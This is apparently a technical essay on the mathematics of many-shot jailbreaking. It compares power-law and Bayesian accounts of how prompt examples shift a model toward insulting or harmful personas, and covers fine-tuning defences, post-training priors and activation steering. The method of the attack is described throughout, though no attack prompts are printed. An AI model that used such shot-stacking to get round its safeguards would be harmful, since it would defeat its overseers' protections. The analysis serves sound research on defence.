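Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law but reached a different conclusion about training. They plotted the NLL per token on four datasets for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 0 to 48 shots. Fine-tuning on about 4,000 conversations changed the slope. In one of their two prompt formats, the intercept on the insult data was 0.37 both before and after fine-tuning, while the slope went from −0.013 to +0.005. A positive slope means that more bad examples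 made the bad answer slightly less likely. In the other format, the slopes on two datasets absent from training also ended up positive. One slope stayed clearly negative, at −0.011, on the harmful-question dataset that supplied training examples.

Fine-tuning also changed the model's replies to 48-shot insult prompts. One of two automated judges rated 4% of the original model's replies as acceptable and 100% of the fine-tuned model's.

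Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their better result to the varied formatting of their training prompts. The range of prompt lengths may matter as much. They trained on prompts of 8 to 65 examples and tested on at most 48, within the training range, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on 30. Neither experiment shows what happens at several hundred shots after training like Ackerman and Panickssery's.

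Bigelow and colleagues later reproduced the many-shot curves, also on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with yes/no persona questions and up to 128 shots. The persona answered "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model would have gained nothing by repeating the more common answer. The probability of the persona's answer rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. This S-shape is compatible with a power law in the NLL. If $K=0$ and every question has the same NLL, the probability is $\exp(-Cn^{-\alpha})$, which is also S-shaped plotted against $\log n$.

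### Bayes' rule predicts a steeper curve

With two personas and independent examples, Bayes' rule gives a different kind of curve. Let $w_n$ be the posterior probability of the target persona after $n$ examples. Suppose this persona gives the specified answer with probability $a$, and the alternative gives it with a lower probability $b$. The model's NLL is then

$$-\log\big[a\,w_n+b\,(1-w_n)\big]=-\log a\;-\;\log\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac{b}{a}\Big)(1-w_n)\Big].$$

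The first term plays the role of $K$. A persona that gives the answer 90% of the time leaves a floor of 0.105 nats. The second term is the remaining error, and once the persona is very likely it is close to $(1-b/a)(1-w_n)$. If each example adds $d$ to the log-odds, then

$$1-w_n\approx\frac{p(c')}{p(c)}\,e^{-dn}.$$

The remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of shots. On a log-log plot, exponential decay curves down more and more steeply and never becomes a straight line.

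In the earlier example, with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.45$, the odds start at 1 to 999 and double with each shot. The error above the floor falls from 0.0005 nats after 20 shots to less than a billionth of a nat after 40, whereas a power law with $\alpha=1$ would only halve it over the same interval.

The insult data roughly show the same conflict. Claude 2.0's rate of insulting replies passed 50% at around 8 shots and 90% at around 256. If the insulting persona always insulted and its odds started at 1 to 999, its log-odds would have had to rise by 0.86 per shot to reach even odds after 8 shots. At that pace, the rate would have passed 90% by the eleventh shot.

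Differences between examples do not remove the conflict. If examples carry unequal amounts of evidence, the average of $1-w_n$ over random prompts is still at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(c')}{p(c)}}\;B^n,\qquad B=\sum_x\sqrt{p(x\mid c)\,p(x\mid c')}<1,$$

where $x$ runs over possible examples and the prompts come from the persona $c$. Averaging over final questions does not help either, because the question affects $a$ and $b$ but leaves $w_n$ alone. A longer list of personas gives a sum of several exponentials, and the slowest of them eventually dominates. To get a power law, a Bayesian model has to drop one of its other assumptions.

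### A character that comes in degrees

One option is to replace the short list of personas with a continuous scale. Suppose the hidden variable is a rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the speaker shows the behaviour on any one occasion, and suppose every rate is equally probable beforehand. After $n$ examples that all show the behaviour, the posterior density is $(n+1)\,\theta^n$. The probability that the next answer shows it too is

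$$\int_0^1\theta\,(n+1)\,\theta^n\,d\theta=\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the NLL is $\log\frac{n+2}{n+1}$. This is about $1/(n+1)$, a bounded power law with $C=1$, $n_c=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $K=0$. The decline is slow because rates just below 1 predict almost the same examples as a rate of exactly 1, so it takes many examples to tell them apart.

Other priors change how soon the decline begins, but not its exponent. With a Beta prior, a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with parameters $A$ and $B'$, the predicted probability is $(A+n)/(A+B'+n)$, and the NLL eventually falls as $B'/n$. Priors with the same average can require very different numbers of shots to raise the predicted probability. For example, a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.1% reaches 50% after 998 shots if $A=1$ and $B'=999$, but after a single shot if $A=0.001$ and $B'=0.999$.

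A distinct character among the degrees gives a steeper curve. Put half of the prior on a speaker who always shows the behaviour, and spread the other half evenly over all rates. The probability of the next matching answer is then exactly

$$1-\frac{1}{(n+2)^2},$$

so the error falls roughly as $1/n^2$. It would be tempting to take an exponent near 2 as the trace of a sharply defined persona. But the exponent also depends on how much of the prior lies on rates close to 1, and nobody knows that for a real model.

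An exponent of 1 can also arise without any inference about a speaker. Anil and colleagues analysed a toy network in which early layers condense each example into a vector and one attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens) averages these vectors with equal weights. The rest of the network depends on the examples only through that average. The average of $n$ random vectors differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. These deviations average to zero, so their direct effect on the expected probability of the answer cancels out, leaving an effect that depends on the squared deviation and shrinks like $1/n$. The network therefore approaches its final probability as a power law, although it contains no prior and no characters. Because its exponent is fixed at 1, this mechanism cannot on its own explain why larger models had larger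 exponents.

### Averages over unequal cases

Averaging can also produce a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed this for repeated attempts at the same problem. Those attempts are independent and nothing accumulates in the prompt, so their data do not concern shots.

If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on one attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. For individual items, Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and in several chat models on 159 jailbreaking prompts. But for most models, the negative logarithm of the *average* success rate followed a power law, because a few nearly impossible items made up a growing share of the remaining failures.

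They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of $p_i$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero and, under mild regularity conditions, only then. A uniform distribution of $p_i$ gives an exponent of 1. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, as the theory predicts. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no tail of nearly impossible prompts, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

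The same reasoning can produce the exact formula that Anil and colleagues fitted to shots. What follows is original working and not a result of either paper, although the integral is a textbook one. Suppose the error in each case falls as $C e^{-rn}$, and the rate $r$ varies between cases according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with shape $\alpha$ and rate parameter $n_c$. The average error is

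$$\int_0^\infty C e^{-rn}\;\frac{n_c^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,r^{\alpha-1}e^{-n_c r}\,dr
=\frac{C\,n_c^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\int_0^\infty r^{\alpha-1}e^{-(n+n_c)r}\,dr .$$

The remaining integral equals $\Gamma(\alpha)/(n+n_c)^{\alpha}$, so the average is

$$C\left(\frac{n_c}{n+n_c}\right)^{\alpha}=C\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

This is the bounded power law with $K=0$, and adding the same floor to every case restores $K$. The average rate is $\alpha/n_c$, and $\alpha$ describes how many cases improve very little with each example. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $n_c=5$, the average rate is 0.1 per shot. After 100 shots, cases with small rates account for nearly all of the remaining error, and the average rate weighted by that error is only 0.005.

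The result holds only if the starting error $C$ is uncorrelated with $r$ and each case declines exponentially from the start. A rare persona does not meet the second condition, because its NLL falls almost linearly at first and declines exponentially only after the persona has become likely.

A more serious difficulty is identifying the cases. The published curves average over final questions, but in the two-persona model every question shares the same $w_n$ and therefore the same rate. Questions can have different rates only if they depend on different hidden variables. For instance, the examples might be strong evidence that the speaker lies to strangers and weak evidence that he lies to friends. This account describes many separate habits, each with its own learning speed, and gives up the idea that the language model infers one character who explains all the answers.

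The spread can instead lie among the hypotheses within a single inference. In the rule of succession, substituting $\theta=e^{-r}$ turns the uniform prior on $\theta$ into a gamma distribution of $r$ with shape 1. The probability of $n$ matching examples in a row, $1/(n+1)$, is then an average of the exponentials $e^{-rn}$ over this distribution. Under this explanation, each question taken alone would show a power law, so plotting the NLL separately for each question would help to distinguish the two explanations.

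### Evidence that counts for less

The other assumption that a Bayesian model could drop is that every example carries the same weight. Examples in a prompt often repeat one another, and a reader who noticed this would learn less from the fiftieth than from the first. Suppose the $i$-th example adds $d\,i^{-\delta}$ to the log-odds. For $\delta$ below 1, the total evidence after $n$ examples is about

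$$d\sum_{i=1}^{n} i^{-\delta}\approx\frac{d}{1-\delta}\,n^{1-\delta},$$

which grows more slowly than $n$. Bigelow and colleagues build such a discount into their model and fit its exponent to data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) derives the same sublinear growth for training. It defines the effective number of training examples as the loss that a network removes in $N$ updates, divided by the loss that an ideal Bayesian learner removes in one. If the network's excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, the effective number grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$. Since the derivation starts from a power law in the loss, it cannot also explain where the power law comes from.

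If the total evidence grows as $n^{1-\delta}$ with $0<\delta<1$, the remaining error becomes proportional to $\exp(-\text{constant}\times n^{1-\delta})$. This is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law. The error follows a power law when $\delta=1$, because the total evidence then grows as $d\log n$ and the error falls as $n^{-d}$. If $\delta$ is larger than 1, the total evidence is finite, and the model never becomes certain of the persona however many examples it gets.

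The table gives the share of the initial error that remains under four assumptions, using illustrative rates. In the exponential column, the log of the error falls by 0.1 per shot. The gamma column uses the parameters from the example above. The discounted column uses $\delta=0.5$ and a constant chosen to match the exponential column at ten shots.

| Shots | Equal evidence (exponential) | Discounted evidence | Rule of succession | Gamma-distributed rates |
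|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 37% | 37% | 17% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Between 10 and 100 shots, the error falls by a factor of 8.7 with discounted evidence and by a factor of 8.5 under the rule of succession. In that range, a researcher with noisy data could easily mistake the stretched exponential from discounted evidence for a power law with an exponent close to 1. By 1,000 shots, the two errors differ by a factor of more than 40. The published curves mostly stop at a few hundred shots or earlier, so their straightness does not rule out discounted evidence.

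### What the fit says about characters

The power law is evidence against the simplest model of persona inference, which has two fixed characters and gives every example the same weight. If the power law holds over the full range that Anil and colleagues measured, the remaining error is far larger than that model predicts.

The power law is much weaker evidence for characters of any other kind. The base model followed the same law on trivia and logic questions, where the examples demonstrate a task and no particular personality. A prior over degrees of a trait, a mixture of separate habits, and an attention head that averages its inputs can all produce curves of this form. The fitted exponent reflects how much weight lies on slow cases or on near-identical hypotheses, but it doesn't show which of the three a network contains.

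The effect of training is less informative than it first appears, because a Bayesian model that may change either its prior or its likelihoods can accommodate both an unchanged slope and a flattened one after the fact. When the persona is already likely, the remaining error is the product of the prior odds against the persona and a function of $n$. Lowering the persona's prior therefore raises the whole curve by a constant factor and leaves the slope unchanged, as Anil and colleagues observed. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar reading by fitting a law derived from Bayes' rule. But Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope, which would require a change in the likelihoods. The fine-tuned model would have to treat a long run of bad examples as weak evidence about the next reply, or even as a sign that a good one follows.

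The mathematics, unlike informal talk of characters, predicts how much longer a prompt must be after training makes a persona rarer. If each shot provides equal evidence, as in the earlier example, each tenfold cut in the prior odds adds the same number of shots. Under a power law, such a cut multiplies the required number by $10^{1/\alpha}$, provided it raises $C$ tenfold. Researchers could test this by training several copies of a model to different degrees and recording how many shots each needs to reach the same NLL.

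Such a test would need longer prompts than most published fits used. Ackerman and Panickssery measured up to 48 shots and estimated that one of their fine-tuned models would begin to give way at about 256. That forecast assumes that the line stays straight out to more than five times as many shots as they measured.

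## A scaling law derived from Bayes' rule

Anil and colleagues fitted a power law to measured curves, and Bayesian interpretations of it came later. Arora and colleagues instead used Bayes' rule to derive how the probability of the next example should change with the number of examples in the prompt, then compared that curve with the power law and two other formulas on the same data.

### From the posterior to a curve

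The derivation starts with a list of $M$ tasks, $T_1$ to $T_M$. A task can be a persona, such as "answers personality questions as a narcissist would". Each task has a prior $\rho_m$ and gives every possible example $\sigma$ a fixed probability $p(\sigma\mid T_m)$. If the $n$ examples in a prompt $D$ are independent given the task, the posterior is

$$p(T_m\mid D)=\frac{\rho_m\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(D_i\mid T_m)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_j\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(D_i\mid T_j)}.$$

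The mixture formula then gives the probability of the next example:

$$p(\sigma\mid D)=\frac{\sum_m \rho_m\,p(\sigma\mid T_m)\prod_i p(D_i\mid T_m)}{\sum_m \rho_m\prod_i p(D_i\mid T_m)}.$$

The numerator is the denominator with one more factor in each term, for the example still to come. Arora and colleagues then assume that all the examples are identical, including the next one. If that example has probability $P_m$ under task $T_m$, each product becomes a power:

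$$p_n=\frac{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m\,P_m^{\,n}}.$$

Real prompts contain different examples instead of repeating one, so in practice $P_m$ is an average over examples, which introduces an error. Suppose a persona gives its typical answer with probability 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest, while the alternative gives it with probability 0.5 on every question. The persona's average probability is 0.745, so the formula counts $\log(0.745/0.5)$, or 0.40 nats, of evidence per example. Bayes' rule instead adds the log ratios for the individual examples, which average only 0.34 nats.

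### Fewer parameters and an efficiency coefficient

Fitting $M$ tasks together requires the probability of each task's examples under every task. These probabilities form an $M \times M$ grid, and the priors bring the total to $M^2+M$ parameters. As examples of task $T_k$ accumulate, the curve settles at $P_{k,k}$, the probability that the task gives to its own examples. At most, the $M$ diagonal entries can therefore be read directly from the curves, and a fitting routine can set the others to almost anything that reduces the error.

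Arora and colleagues reduce this freedom by tying parameters, so that several share one value. They assume that task $T_m$ gives the same probability to examples from every other task. That leaves $M$ diagonal entries, $M$ shared entries and $M$ priors, or $3M$ parameters in total. Tying cuts the count from 30 to 15 with five tasks but leaves it at 6 with two.

They then add one parameter, the efficiency coefficient $K$, which multiplies the number of examples. (It has nothing to do with the floor $K$ in the power law.) Their reason is that a language model reads token by token, an example may contain several tokens, and some examples are more informative than others. When only the demonstrated task ($+$) and a single alternative ($-$) matter, the law is

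$$p_n=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

This is the same as what statisticians call tempering, which means raising the likelihood of each example to the power $K$ before applying Bayes' rule. Setting $K=1$ gives the ordinary Bayes' rule, and a $K$ below 1 gives each example less weight. In the persona example above, $K=0.86$ would correct the error from averaging, so a fitted $K$ below 1 may partly compensate for the assumption that the examples are identical.

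### Two tasks in numbers

Suppose a model has two personas, a polite one with a prior of 98% and an insulting one with a prior of 2%. The prompt contains insulting replies, each with probability 0.8 under the insulting persona and 0.2 under the polite one. If $K=1$, each reply multiplies the odds of the insulting persona by 4.

Before any examples, the chance of an insulting reply is $0.02\times0.8+0.98\times0.2=0.212$. After one example, the law gives

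$$p_1=\frac{0.02\times0.8^2+0.98\times0.2^2}{0.02\times0.8+0.98\times0.2}=\frac{0.052}{0.212}=0.245.$$

| Examples | Probability of the insulting persona ($K=1$) | Chance of an insulting reply ($K=1$) | Chance of an insulting reply ($K=0.25$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 24.5% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 34.8% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 83.9% | 70.4% | 24.5% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 80.0% | 34.8% |
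| 16 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 70.4% |

The last column has the same values as the one before it, but each takes four times as many examples to reach. $K$ stretches the curve horizontally without changing its starting point or final level.

The remaining error falls exponentially, as in any model with a few fixed personas, so this law conflicts with the power law in the many-shot data. Tempering only slows the decay, which stays exponential. Arora and colleagues could still find that the two laws fit about equally well because they score fits on probabilities instead of the NLL. If the true probability is 0.999 and a formula gives 0.99, the formula is off by only 0.009 in probability, but its NLL is ten times too high. Their measure is therefore barely affected by the part of the curve where the two laws differ most.

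### Tests on GINC

The score is the normalized root-mean-square error, which is the typical gap between the measured and predicted probabilities divided by the average measured probability. An error of 0.03 therefore means that predictions are typically off by 3% of that average.

Arora and colleagues trained transformers of seven depths on GINC, the synthetic text with five hidden concepts that Xie and colleagues designed. Xie and colleagues had trained all their networks for the same number of steps, which left the small ones poorly trained, so Arora and colleagues equalized the total computation. Networks with one or two layers did not learn from examples in the prompt. For the other five depths, Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian law with the power law, its bounded variant, and a logistic function of $\log n$. They fitted each law to the complete curve, then refitted it to only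 the first part and measured the error on the rest. The table gives averages over the five depths.

| Law | Parameters for five tasks | Error on the complete curve | Error after fitting the first 5% | First 10% | First 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (tied) | 16 | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.0439 | 0.0347 |
| Power law | 15 | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.0415 | 0.0342 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.0572 | 0.0356 |
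| Logistic | 20 | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.0611 | 0.0354 |

The Bayesian law had the highest error on complete curves, by a tiny margin, but the lowest error at every depth when fitted to only the first 5% of the curve. If the curves fill the networks' 1,024-token window, that forecast used only four or five examples of ten tokens each. With 10% of the curve, the power law was slightly better on average.

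The advantage also depends on the tying. Without it, the law follows more directly from Bayes' rule and fits complete curves about as well as the logistic function (0.0269), but it had the largest error of all (0.1820) when extrapolating from the first 5%. Arora and colleagues also tried the opposite scheme, in which all the wrong tasks give a task's examples the same probability. That version scored 0.0603, hardly better than the power law. The accuracy of the forecast therefore comes partly from a convenient simplification, not from Bayes' rule alone.

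The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, like the true priors in GINC, and they became more equal when the examples in the prompt were longer. The fitted $K$ mostly rose with example length, as it should if longer examples carry more evidence. These results give some support for reading the parameters literally. But equal priors are a weak test, because almost any fitting method would produce them from five similar curves. Training on concepts in unequal proportions, such as 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, would be a harder test.

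### Seven models from 1B to 405B parameters

Arora and colleagues then tested the same four laws on seven instruction-tuned models, three from Google's Gemma family and four from Meta's Llama family. The examples came from six datasets. Two tested reasoning or common sense, three tested dark personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) with yes/no questions, and the last paired harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with compliant replies. For each model and dataset, they built 50 prompts that filled a window of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens. They discarded the last 10% of the window because many models deteriorated there.

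The average errors were 0.1599 for the logistic function, 0.1628 for the Bayesian law, 0.1637 for the bounded power law and 0.1675 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic function's error was significantly lower than the Bayesian law's.

These averages combine datasets with very different errors. On the four Llama models, errors on the personality questions were small, below 0.07 for every law, while errors on the harmful requests ranged from 0.19 to 0.81. All four laws failed about equally on the harmful requests. On the personality questions, the Bayesian law had the highest error of the four on all three traits for Llama 3.1 8B, but for Llama 3.1 405B it was clearly better than the power law and about level with the other two.

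Arora and colleagues argue that the attention-head toy model of Anil and colleagues cannot be the real mechanism, because formulas that level off at both ends fit the real models better than the pure power law does. The average gap between the best and the worst formula is less than 0.01, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

All these scores come from fits to complete curves, so they measure how well each law describes the data, not how well it forecasts. The good forecasts come from GINC, where a small network had learned a mixture of five sources and the prompts came from one of them. They show that the tied law is a sensible choice for such a network when only a few examples are available. But a persona in a real model competes with an unknown number of others, and some examples of it are more informative than others. A researcher could test forecasting on data like these by fitting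 each law to the first few shots of the personality questions and scoring it on the rest.

### Does post-training change only the prior?

Because the parameters are interpretable, Arora and colleagues could ask which of them post-training changes when it suppresses a behaviour. It might lower the behaviour's prior $\rho_m$ without changing the diagonal entry $P_{m,m}$, which they treat as the model's knowledge of the task. Enough examples would then restore the behaviour in full.

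They tried two kinds of post-training on the GINC networks. In supervised fine-tuning, a network received more text from only one concept, in amounts from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data. The fitted prior moved abruptly onto the favoured concept once the amount passed a threshold, which was higher for larger networks. The diagonal entries of the other four concepts also fell with enough training, at about the same amount for networks of every size. So fine-tuning changed mainly the prior when it was modest, but also changed the knowledge when it was heavy. The error of the Bayesian law rose from about 0.03 at the smallest amount of fine-tuning in their detailed results to 0.11 at the largest, and the other laws did no better.

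The other kind was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred text came from the favoured concept and the rejected text from one of the others. DPO lowered the diagonal entries of all five concepts, including the favoured one. Its objective rewards a larger gap between the two probabilities, measured relative to the original model, so a network can improve its score by making both texts less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. DPO also changed the curves' shape so much that every law fitted them worse. In a separate run with poorly trained small networks, the favoured concept collapsed completely and none of the formulas could describe the result.

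To study a real model, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta post-trained to follow instructions. Instruct had lower fitted priors on the three dark traits and on the harmful requests, but both models' posteriors eventually approached certainty. They concluded that instruction-tuning changes the prior over tasks but not task knowledge, perhaps because it uses much less computation than pretraining.

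Their other fitted parameters do not support as clean a division. The table gives rounded values, and it has two entries per model for the personality questions because Arora and colleagues fitted each trait together with its opposite.

| Dataset | $K$, Base | $K$, Instruct | Diagonal entries, Base | Diagonal entries, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
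| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

On the harmful requests, the diagonal entry fell by more than half, which is a change in knowledge by the standard that Arora and colleagues applied to GINC. But the entry is the probability that the reply begins with "Here is how", so it measures the model's willingness to start such a reply more than its ability to write one. On the personality questions, the entries rose from about 0.6 to almost 1, and $K$ fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2. The other parameters all changed along with the prior.

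### Can a curve reveal the prior?

The two-task law is easier to examine in this form:

$$p_n=P^-+(P^+-P^-)\;\sigma(L_0+s\,n),\qquad L_0=\log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-},\qquad s=K\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The lower level, upper level, position and steepness of a complete S-shaped curve determine $P^-$, $P^+$, the prior odds and $K$, respectively. A researcher who can see the whole curve without noise can therefore separate the prior from the efficiency coefficient.

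With only part of the curve, that is no longer possible. While the persona is still unlikely, the formula is approximately

$$p_n\approx P^-+(P^+-P^-)\,\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\,e^{sn},$$

in which the prior odds appear only as a product with $P^+-P^-$. Take a persona with a prior of 0.1%, $P^+=0.9$ and $K=0.091$, and another with a prior of 0.4%, $P^+=0.3$ and $K=0.182$. Let $P^-$ be 0.1 in both cases. Over the first 15 examples, the two predicted curves never differ by more than 0.001. By the sixtieth, the persona's answer has a probability of 90% in one case and 30% in the other. Fitting several tasks together with shared priors supplies some of the missing information, which helps to explain why the tied law forecast well on GINC.

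The opposite problem arises when a persona is likely from the start. The data then contain only the upper part of the curve, and a change in $P^-$ can offset a change in the fitted prior. Llama 3.1 8B Base has a related problem. Half of the statements in these question sets, which Bigelow and colleagues also used, call for a "yes", so a model that ignored the statements would give the matching answer at most about half of the time. The base model's final levels of 0.53 to 0.63 are hardly above that, and a prior inferred from so small a rise is uncertain. This also makes a comparison of Base with Instruct uncertain, since it depends on both priors.

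The fitted $K$ alone also does not show how quickly a model learns from examples, because the evidence per example is the product $K\log(P^+/P^-)$. On the psychopathy questions, $K$ is more than twice as high in Base as in Instruct. But if $P^-$ were, hypothetically, 0.4 in Base and 0.01 in Instruct, each example would add 0.06 nats in Base and 0.29 in Instruct, so Instruct would learn almost five times as fast despite its lower $K$.

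Even a well-determined $L_0$ may not be a prior in the ordinary sense. It is the log-odds of the persona before any examples, so it includes the effect of anything else the prompts share. Arora and colleagues wrote the prompts for the instruction-tuned models in each model's own chat format. If post-training taught Instruct to treat this format as strong evidence for a well-behaved Assistant, the fit would show a lower prior for every other persona, even if post-training had left their priors unchanged. Distinguishing a change in the priors from a change in the effect of the format would require testing the same examples in several formats, including plain text.

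### What later work changes and disputes

Arora and colleagues write that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account. But because formulas without any Bayesian basis fit equally well, they "do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners". They add that earlier proofs concern toy models far simpler than natural language, and that exact Bayesian reasoning at the scale of the web may be beyond current models, though these models could still approximate it.

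The approximation can be very close on toy problems with a known prior, as in the coin-flip experiment of Aswadi and colleagues. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on synthetic prediction problems whose correct Bayesian answer can be computed. With enough pretraining, the network's error almost exactly matched that of the Bayesian mixture, and the gap essentially vanished after three or four examples.

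Ujváry et al. (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, ran small-scale experiments on prompts unlike the training data and found that transformers settled on a single mixture component less readily than Bayes' rule requires. They compare this to tempered inference, and the efficiency coefficient $K$ is a tempering exponent. The fitted values of $K$ for Llama's personality questions, all below 0.17, also suggest slow updating, although $K$ also absorbs the errors from averaging unequal examples. A law with a free $K$ can fit slow updating, but then it no longer tests whether the model updates at the rate Bayes' rule requires.

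Their other finding, which the scaling law does not cover, is that transformers sometimes generalized correctly to new combinations of familiar parts even where the Bayesian posterior was undefined. The posterior is undefined when every hypothesis assigns the prompt a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. Ujváry et al. conclude that no form of generalized Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain this behaviour. If characters work the same way, a model could play one with a combination of traits that no author in its training data had, and a fixed list of $M$ personas would not include it.

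Bigelow and colleagues keep the prior but assume that the probability of the persona's answer equals the model's posterior probability for the persona, which fixes the lower level of the curve at 0 and the upper level at 1. They also discount the evidence, so that it grows as $n^{1-\alpha}$. Fixing the two levels prevents a trade-off between the levels and the prior, but Llama 3.1 8B Base would not satisfy the assumption, because its final levels are near 0.6. Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested the Instruct model, whose levels come close to 1. They also changed the model's internal activations and measured how far the whole curve moved, which can't be done by fitting a prompt curve.

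## Prompts as evidence and activation steering as a change of prior

Arora and colleagues could only infer a persona's prior log-odds (its log-odds before any examples) from the shape of a fitted curve. Bigelow and colleagues tried to change the prior directly with activation steering, which adds a vector to a language model's internal activations. They varied the steering strength and, separately, the number of examples in the prompt. In their account, examples supply evidence for a persona and steering changes its prior, so the two effects on the log-odds should add. They released the paper in November 2025, revised it in March 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year.

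### A vector made from contrasting answers

While a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a steering vector is a direction in that space.

Bigelow and colleagues built theirs by contrastive activation addition, a method from earlier work. It needs two sets of texts that differ in the trait of interest, $D_c$ for the persona and $D_{c'}$ for its opposite. The researcher records the activations $v(x)$ at the last token of each text $x$, in one chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

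$$d=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}v(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{c'}|}\sum_{x\in D_{c'}}v(x).$$

Suppose the persona is a devoted stamp collector. Each text asks whether the model would make a certain statement, such as "I could happily spend a weekend sorting stamps", and ends with "Yes" or "No". One set of texts contains the collector's answers and the other contains the opposite answers. If the collector would answer "No" to half of the statements, the difference between the two words largely cancels out of $d$, leaving whatever separates the collector's answers from other people's.

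To steer, the researcher adds $m\cdot d$ to the activations in that layer, where $m$ is the steering strength. A negative $m$ steers away from the persona. The model's weights don't change. Bigelow and colleagues tried every second layer, and steering worked best at layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 14 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Steering had no clear effect in most other layers.

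### Why the shift is a constant

The argument rests on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the amount of the concept as the distance along that direction. If this is true of personas, a linear formula can read the log-odds of persona $c$ from the activations $v$:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid v)}{p(c'\mid v)}=w\cdot v+b_0 .$$

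Here $w$ is a fixed vector, $b_0$ is a fixed number, and the dot product $w\cdot v$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Steering replaces $v$ by $v+m\,d$, which gives

$$w\cdot(v+m\,d)+b_0=(w\cdot v+b_0)+m\,(w\cdot d).$$

The extra term does not contain $v$, so it is the same for every prompt. Steering with strength $m$ adds $am$ to the log-odds, where $a = w\cdot d$.

Bigelow and colleagues also assume that $w$ points along $d$ and that the directions of different concepts are nearly perpendicular. The shift is constant even without these assumptions. The second one matters for the other personas, because steering changes the log-odds of a persona with readout vector $w_j$ by $m\,(w_j\cdot d)$, which is zero only if $w_j$ and $d$ are perpendicular. In an experiment on emotions in *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering varied systematically with its strength, but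 steering for sadness also changed measured anger.

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior log-odds are the sum of the prior log-odds and the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change of prior because they model it as adding a term that does not depend on the prompt, and such a term can be counted as part of the prior. It would be mathematically equivalent to count the term as a fixed piece of evidence, like an opening line, "I collect stamps", that was worth the same amount in every conversation. However, the claim that steering does not change how much evidence each example in the prompt provides could be wrong.

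### Adding the examples

The evidence term starts from a simple count. Every example in these prompts matches the persona, so the log-likelihood stays at zero under $c$ and falls by a fixed amount per example under $c'$. That would make the evidence proportional to $n$, the number of shots. Bigelow and colleagues then discount it as *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* does for training. If the loss on the $n$-th example falls as $A\,n^{-\alpha}$, the evidence grows as $\gamma\,n^{1-\alpha}$, with $\gamma=\frac{A}{1-\alpha}$. With $L$ for the posterior log-odds, the full formula is

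$$L=a\,m+b+\gamma\,n^{1-\alpha},\qquad p(\text{persona's answer})=\sigma(L).$$

The four parameters are the steering effect $a$, the prior log-odds $b$, the evidence strength $\gamma$ and the discount exponent $\alpha$. Throughout this section, a positive $L$ favours the persona. One of the paper's equations has the opposite sign inside the sigmoid, which with the usual sigmoid would make the persona less likely as matching examples accumulate.

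With this discount, the remaining error follows a stretched exponential rather than the power law the discount came from, so the discount is better seen as an empirical correction than as a consequence of Bayes' rule.

### How many examples does it take?

The persona becomes more likely than its alternative when $L$ reaches zero. Setting $L=0$ and solving for $n$ gives the crossover number of examples:

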